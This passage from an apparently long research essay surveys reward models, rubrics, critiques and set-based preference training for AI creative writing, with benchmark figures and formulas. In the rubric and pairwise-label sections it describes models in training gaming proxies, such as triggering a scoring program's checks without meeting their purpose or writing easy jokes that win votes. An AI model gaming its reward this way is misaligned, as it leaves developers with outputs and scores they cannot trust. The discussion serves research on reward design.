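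These results come from only one or two training runs per method. In a second task, the researchers trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety research. Rubrics recovered about 35% of the gain, slightly less than the 39% from an uncorrected proxy, while fine-tuning recovered all of it using a tenth of the expert scores. Of the two methods, only fine-tuning showed an advantage in both tasks.

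### The expert was a language model

The "expert" for the stories was Claude Opus 4.1, a larger language model from Anthropic, and no person scored them. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to grade like a larger one, which may be much easier than learning to grade like a person. A recovery of 100% means that Opus scored the stories as highly as those from direct training, but human readers might not have seen any improvement.

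Opus was also an unusually easy expert to learn from. It had instructions to dislike clichés and explicit philosophical musings, and its repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points. Human experts also differ in taste, so a proxy would have to learn from contradictory critiques. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their setup simplifies real expert preferences.

Research on what models and readers notice in a text gives another reason for caution. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used 120 web documents in which people had highlighted sentences for their own purposes. They asked 18 language models to rank the sentences in each document by importance and kept the top 20%. Since readers and models may both favor sentences in certain positions, the researchers subtracted the overlap that position and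 length would produce by chance:

$$\text{excess agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B| - \mathbb{E}|A' \cap B'|}{b}$$

$A$ and $B$ are two selections of $b$ sentences, and $A'$ and $B'$ are random selections of sentences with similar positions and lengths.

| Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two models, median pair | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| A reader and the model closest to readers | 0.047 |

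In a typical document of 70 sentences, each selection contained 14 of them. Two readers' selections shared about four, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared almost nine.

Part of the gap comes from the method, since the models had instructions that the readers didn't. The models' selections also contained their top choices, while the researchers picked at random from the highlights of readers who had marked too many sentences. When the researchers also picked at random from the models' choices, the gap between the GPT-Claude pair and the readers fell by about half, from 0.163 to 0.082. The texts also weren't fiction, and highlighting a sentence is different from judging its quality.

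The best models agreed with readers about as much as another reader did, and no model clearly agreed more. Replacing one reader with a good model might therefore do little harm. Replacing ten readers with ten models is riskier, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that the models share.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a reward model reflects readers' preferences. *UniCreative* (2026), which describes a training method for creative writing, validates its reward model by measuring agreement with judges such as GPT-4o. If the judges share a taste that readers lack, a reward model with the same taste would score well on this test.

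### Reward models built from readers' choices

Three projects have tested reward models on preferences for creative writing, with labels that come at least partly from people. Their accuracy figures are not directly comparable:

| Test set | What the model chooses between | Accuracy from guessing | Best general-purpose model | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Two human stories | 50% | 73% | 78% |
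| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Two machine texts | 50% | 69% | 82% |
| StoryRMB | Four stories, mostly by machines | 25% | 66% | 75% |

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) took the labels for *LitBench* from upvotes on the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. Upvotes are easy to collect but misleading, because an earlier story has more time to gain them. They therefore kept a pair of stories only if the one with more upvotes had appeared later. They also required at least ten upvotes per story and a clear difference in upvotes within each pair. The longer story won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

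This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time reached only 65% accuracy. With about a million pairs that were controlled for posting time but not length, the model learned to prefer longer stories and reached only 70%.

The team then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 online workers to compare the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked stories. The workers' preferences were in line with the model's rankings. But telling the best of 64 stories from the worst is an easy test, and training depends on much smaller differences.

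WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness* (2026), is meant to be harder. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese and excludes texts with grammatical or factual errors. Trained annotators scored the texts for creative quality on a four-point scale. The benchmark includes only pairs where at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. On average, ordinary reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time and general-purpose model judges 53.9%, little better than guessing.

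The paper's summary reports 81.8% for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing, but that is one model's score in English. The other two scored 57% and 63% in English, and the three average about 65% across both languages. The figures for ordinary reward models also need care. One scored 62.6% in English, well above chance, and two others have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which suggests a copying error.

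The two projects also got different results on whether reasoning helps. Fein and colleagues found that asking their trained model to reason first lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. In *Beyond Correctness*, the best results came from a model that reasons. The projects used different texts, labels and models, so neither result settles the question.

*StoryAlign* tested whether models can pick the best of four stories. The best existing model, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and the paper's reward model, StoryReward, reached 75.0%. Existing reward models did worse when the preferred story was written by a person. One common method of scoring stories with a model was right on 94% of comparisons between machine stories but only 54% between human and machine stories. Training on such scores would do little to move a model towards human fiction.

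However, the 94% is partly a product of the labels, since a model judge should do well on labels that other models proposed. Four language models first ranked the machine stories. If they largely agreed, their majority verdict became the label after a person had checked it. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models disagreed strongly.

StoryReward's training data contains few judgments by readers. Of about 100,000 pairs, some 6,000 use readership figures for each story. Another 30,000 compare a human story with a version a model deliberately made worse, and 10,000 compare a continuation written with access to the human original to one written without it. A language model chose the winner in the rest. The team checked the assumptions behind the second and third groups on only 20 examples each.

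StoryReward did well at picking the best of several finished stories, which is a simpler task than training a model. A model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 ideas, and people ranked them. StoryReward's pick ranked above another reward model's pick 68% to 75% of the time. Picking among finished stories is safer than training on the scores because the model writing the stories can't adapt to the reward model's mistakes.

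### What pairwise labels leave out

Even a perfect reward model would only predict the judgment that its labels record. If a share $v$ of readers prefers story A to story B, the usual training formula is satisfied when the difference between their scores is

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{v}{1-v}$$

Suppose readers split evenly between texts A and B after one reading, but 70% would prefer A after a second. First-reading labels would push the difference between the model's scores for A and B towards 0, while second-reading labels would push it towards 0.85. A million more first-reading votes would only make the estimate of 0 more precise.

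The reward model may still reward some of the missing quality, because features that win votes on a first reading, such as vivid characters, may also happen to make a story better on the second. But training a language model on the score can weaken this correlation. If a joke wins as many votes as a vivid character and is easier to write, the language model will learn to write jokes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs and noticed that the winners often had a twist or surprising humor. A language model trained on those votes would presumably learn to supply both, even if they don't make the story worth rereading.

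A reward model that scores one text at a time also misses repetition between stories. In Ye and Benton's experiment, even training on the expert's own scores eventually made the language model's outputs too similar. The researchers had to decide by hand when to stop training.

Labels can also leave out later consequences. Liang and colleagues, for example, trained chatbots on ratings that simulated shoppers gave before learning how their purchases turned out. Fixing each of these problems requires collecting a different kind of judgment, because more labels of the same kind would leave out the same information.

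### Rubrics and critiques as rewards

A rubric can reward qualities that a vote leaves out, if someone lists them. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write criteria for each writing task. Some were specific to the task, and others covered general qualities such as fluency and creativity. During training, another language model used them to compare each new text with a good reference text. The new text earned 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

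Training on rubric rewards raised Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks, from 71.8 to 78.4. The full method reached 83.8. It first trained the model on examples of reflection and revision, then rewarded it both for rubric scores and for finding and fixing real faults in its drafts. WritingBench also uses a model as its judge, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that the two judges share.

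Liu and colleagues report checking their rubrics for consistency with human judgment. This check is necessary, but it doesn't show that the rubrics will still match human judgment after training. To test that, people who haven't seen the rubrics need to compare texts from before and after training, as they would compare a writer's earlier and later drafts.

*RISE-RL* (2026) reports that ordinary rubric training made a small model's creative writing less coherent and worse in style. The paper's own method, which gives the model selective guidance on criteria it keeps failing, improved every quality measured. It also increased variety by 5.8% when six responses were judged together.

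Making a rubric more precise can make scoring faster but may also make the rubric easier to exploit. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models turn written criteria into computer programs. The fastest programs scored texts about 192 times faster than a model judge. On a set of chatbot replies, the best program picked the preferred reply 75% of the time, compared with 62% for a small model applying the written criteria. The researchers warn that a model in training could learn to trigger a program's checks without meeting their purpose. They also note that precise checks on wording are less suited to open-ended tasks, which can be done well in many ways.

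Human critiques offer a way to train the judge itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, start from the problem that a judge choosing between two texts can easily be right by luck, so rewarding every correct choice also reinforces bad reasons. They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preference. A second model learned from the critiques which points a good explanation should cover, then checked the judge's explanations against such a list. If an explanation gets $m$ points right, omits $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its mark is

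$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If three points are right, one is omitted and one is wrong, $q$ is 0.67. The judge receives $q$ times a fixed weight on top of its reward for a correct choice, and no bonus if the choice is wrong.

On seven test sets, including LitBench, the method consistently outperformed rival ways of training a judge. This is the closest human counterpart to Ye and Benton's finding that critiques improve a proxy. However, the test sets measure how well a judge predicts preferences, and a judge that predicts them well may still be unsafe to use as a reward for training a model to write.

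### Training on sets of stories

Set comparisons could supply the judgment about repetition that single-story scores omit, but the training method has to accept a label for a whole set. The usual starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. Let $s(y)$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write story $y$ since training began. For a preferred story $y_w$ and a rejected story $y_l$, DPO reduces

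$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model responds. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, replace each story with the average over a set of $k$ stories:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(y_{w,i}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s(y_{l,i})\right]\right)$$

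The single-pair formula requires every preferred story to become more likely relative to its rejected partner, while the set formula requires this only on average. Suppose that $s$ is 1.0 and 0.2 for two preferred stories and 0.5 and 0.1 for two rejected ones. The preferred stories average 0.6 and the rejected ones 0.3, so the preferred set is ahead even though its weaker story is behind the stronger rejected one. The label can therefore mean that a set is better as a whole without implying that each of its stories is better.

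The team tested the method on fiction with more than 8,000 prompts. The preferred sets contained stories by Llama 3 8B, which the team had told to write in five different genres. The rejected sets came from the older Llama 2 7B, without instructions about genre. The team also tried set versions of identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between preferred and rejected stories. GPT-4o scored the results with the 14 Torrance questions and identified each story's genre:

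| Stories per set | Quality out of 14, DPO | Genre imbalance, DPO | Quality out of 14, IPO | Genre imbalance, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.57 | 0.170 | 10.62 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 10.67 | 0.126 | 11.19 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 11.48 | 0.142 | 10.81 | 0.050 |

The imbalance is 0 if all genres are equally common. Training on sets improved both measures in every case, though larger sets weren't always better. The models are old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. No person compared the sets, and in earlier research AI judges' answers to the Torrance questions barely matched the experts'. The preferred sets were also deliberately varied, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from readers' own choices between sets.

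Some of the benefit of using sets may come from more accurate labels. If a better writer's stories beat a weaker writer's 60% of the time, the average quality of five stories by the better writer will be higher than that of five by the weaker writer about 71% of the time, assuming independent and normally distributed quality. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues labeled every response from a larger model as better than every response from a smaller one. Sets helped with these rough labels, but had no advantage over single pairs when GPT-4o compared the responses and supplied cleaner labels.

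Some methods that mention sets don't reward variety at all. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, contrast a group of accepted answers with a group of rejected ones, and raise the probability

$$P = \frac{\sum_{y \in \text{accepted}} e^{\beta s(y)}}{\sum_{y \in \text{all}} e^{\beta s(y)}}$$

The version with scores puts an answer in the accepted group if it scores above the average for its prompt, so five copies of the same good story would all qualify. This method makes fuller use of single-text scores, but it lacks the information readers provide when they compare sets.

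Newer work adds a measure of variety to the reward. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a baseline method that multiplies a story's quality by its distance from the other stories in its group. On scales from 0 to 1, a story with quality 0.9 and distance 0.2 gets a reward of 0.18, while one with quality 0.5 and distance 0.6 gets 0.30. Training on this reward can therefore push the model toward worse stories that differ more from the others. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos limit this by adding the diversity reward only when a story's quality passes a threshold.

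Software calculates both diversity rewards, so they are proxies too. Readers still need to judge sets of the new stories to check whether the stories differ in ways people notice.

### Where to use slow judgments

Slow judgments can be the reward, correct a faster reward, or test the model while it trains on another reward. Testing needs the fewest judgments.

Using slow judgments directly as the reward leaves no proxy for the model to exploit. It is also simple to explain what the model is learning, because the reward is the judgment the developer wants. But this approach is costly and slow, and the judgment can still miss something, as the loss of variety under Opus's scores shows.

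A more practical way to use slow judgments directly is to collect a few thousand once and train on them with DPO, which needs no new scores. This could work for a modest adjustment, but as training continues, the model's stories become less like the ones people judged. Results from Ye and Benton's first-round proxy, which was trained only on early stories, suggest that old judgments become much less useful.

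Using expert critiques of short stories to correct a proxy offers a better balance. The fine-tuned versions that needed the fewest critiques used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update. At the earlier rate of 1,300 rubric scores a week, 50 experts could supply an update in about eight days, so a run with three updates would pause for a little over three weeks in total. The main objection is that nobody has shown the same reduction in critiques with human experts, whose tastes differ.

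Correction is less promising for rereading and reader panels. With the spreads assumed earlier, differences between texts account for only about 6% of the variation in single readers' rereading gains, so about 60 readers would have to read a story twice for its average gain to reach a reliability of 0.8. A proxy can learn from less reliable labels, but it would need a great many of them. Reader panels can give fairly precise results for a book, but they cover too few books for a proxy to learn much from them.

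Developers can use slow judgments **as a held-out test**, keeping them out of training and using them only to decide when to stop. Any protocol is suitable, including a panel, because only a few versions of the model need to be judged. The judgments also stay independent of the proxy. Ye and Benton added the scores from their checks to the pool they used to choose the next proxy. This saved expert time, but the proxy's later agreement with those scores was no longer an independent test.

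A developer can use a slow test without pausing training for each check. They can save a copy of the model every 100 steps, let the run finish, and then send readers stories from all the copies in random order. A two-week rereading study then delays the choice of copy by two weeks in total, rather than two weeks for every check. Any computing time spent after the best copy is wasted, but that is usually a small loss compared with repeated waiting.

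A test can detect damage but doesn't show how to fix it, which is the argument against relying on a test alone. If the proxy is poor, the best copy may be barely better than the untrained model, as when the uncorrected grader recovered only 8%. Small checks can also miss a gradual decline. If story scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin for a difference between two checks of 100 stories is about 4 points.

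Choosing the highest of many noisy results also makes the winner look better than it is. If ten copies are equally good and each has the same 100-story check, the highest average will exceed the true one by about 2.3 points by luck. The developer should measure the chosen copy again with new stories and different readers. If that test confirms that the copy is worse than an earlier one, it is better to resume training from the earlier copy with a corrected proxy, because Ye and Benton found over-optimization difficult to reverse.
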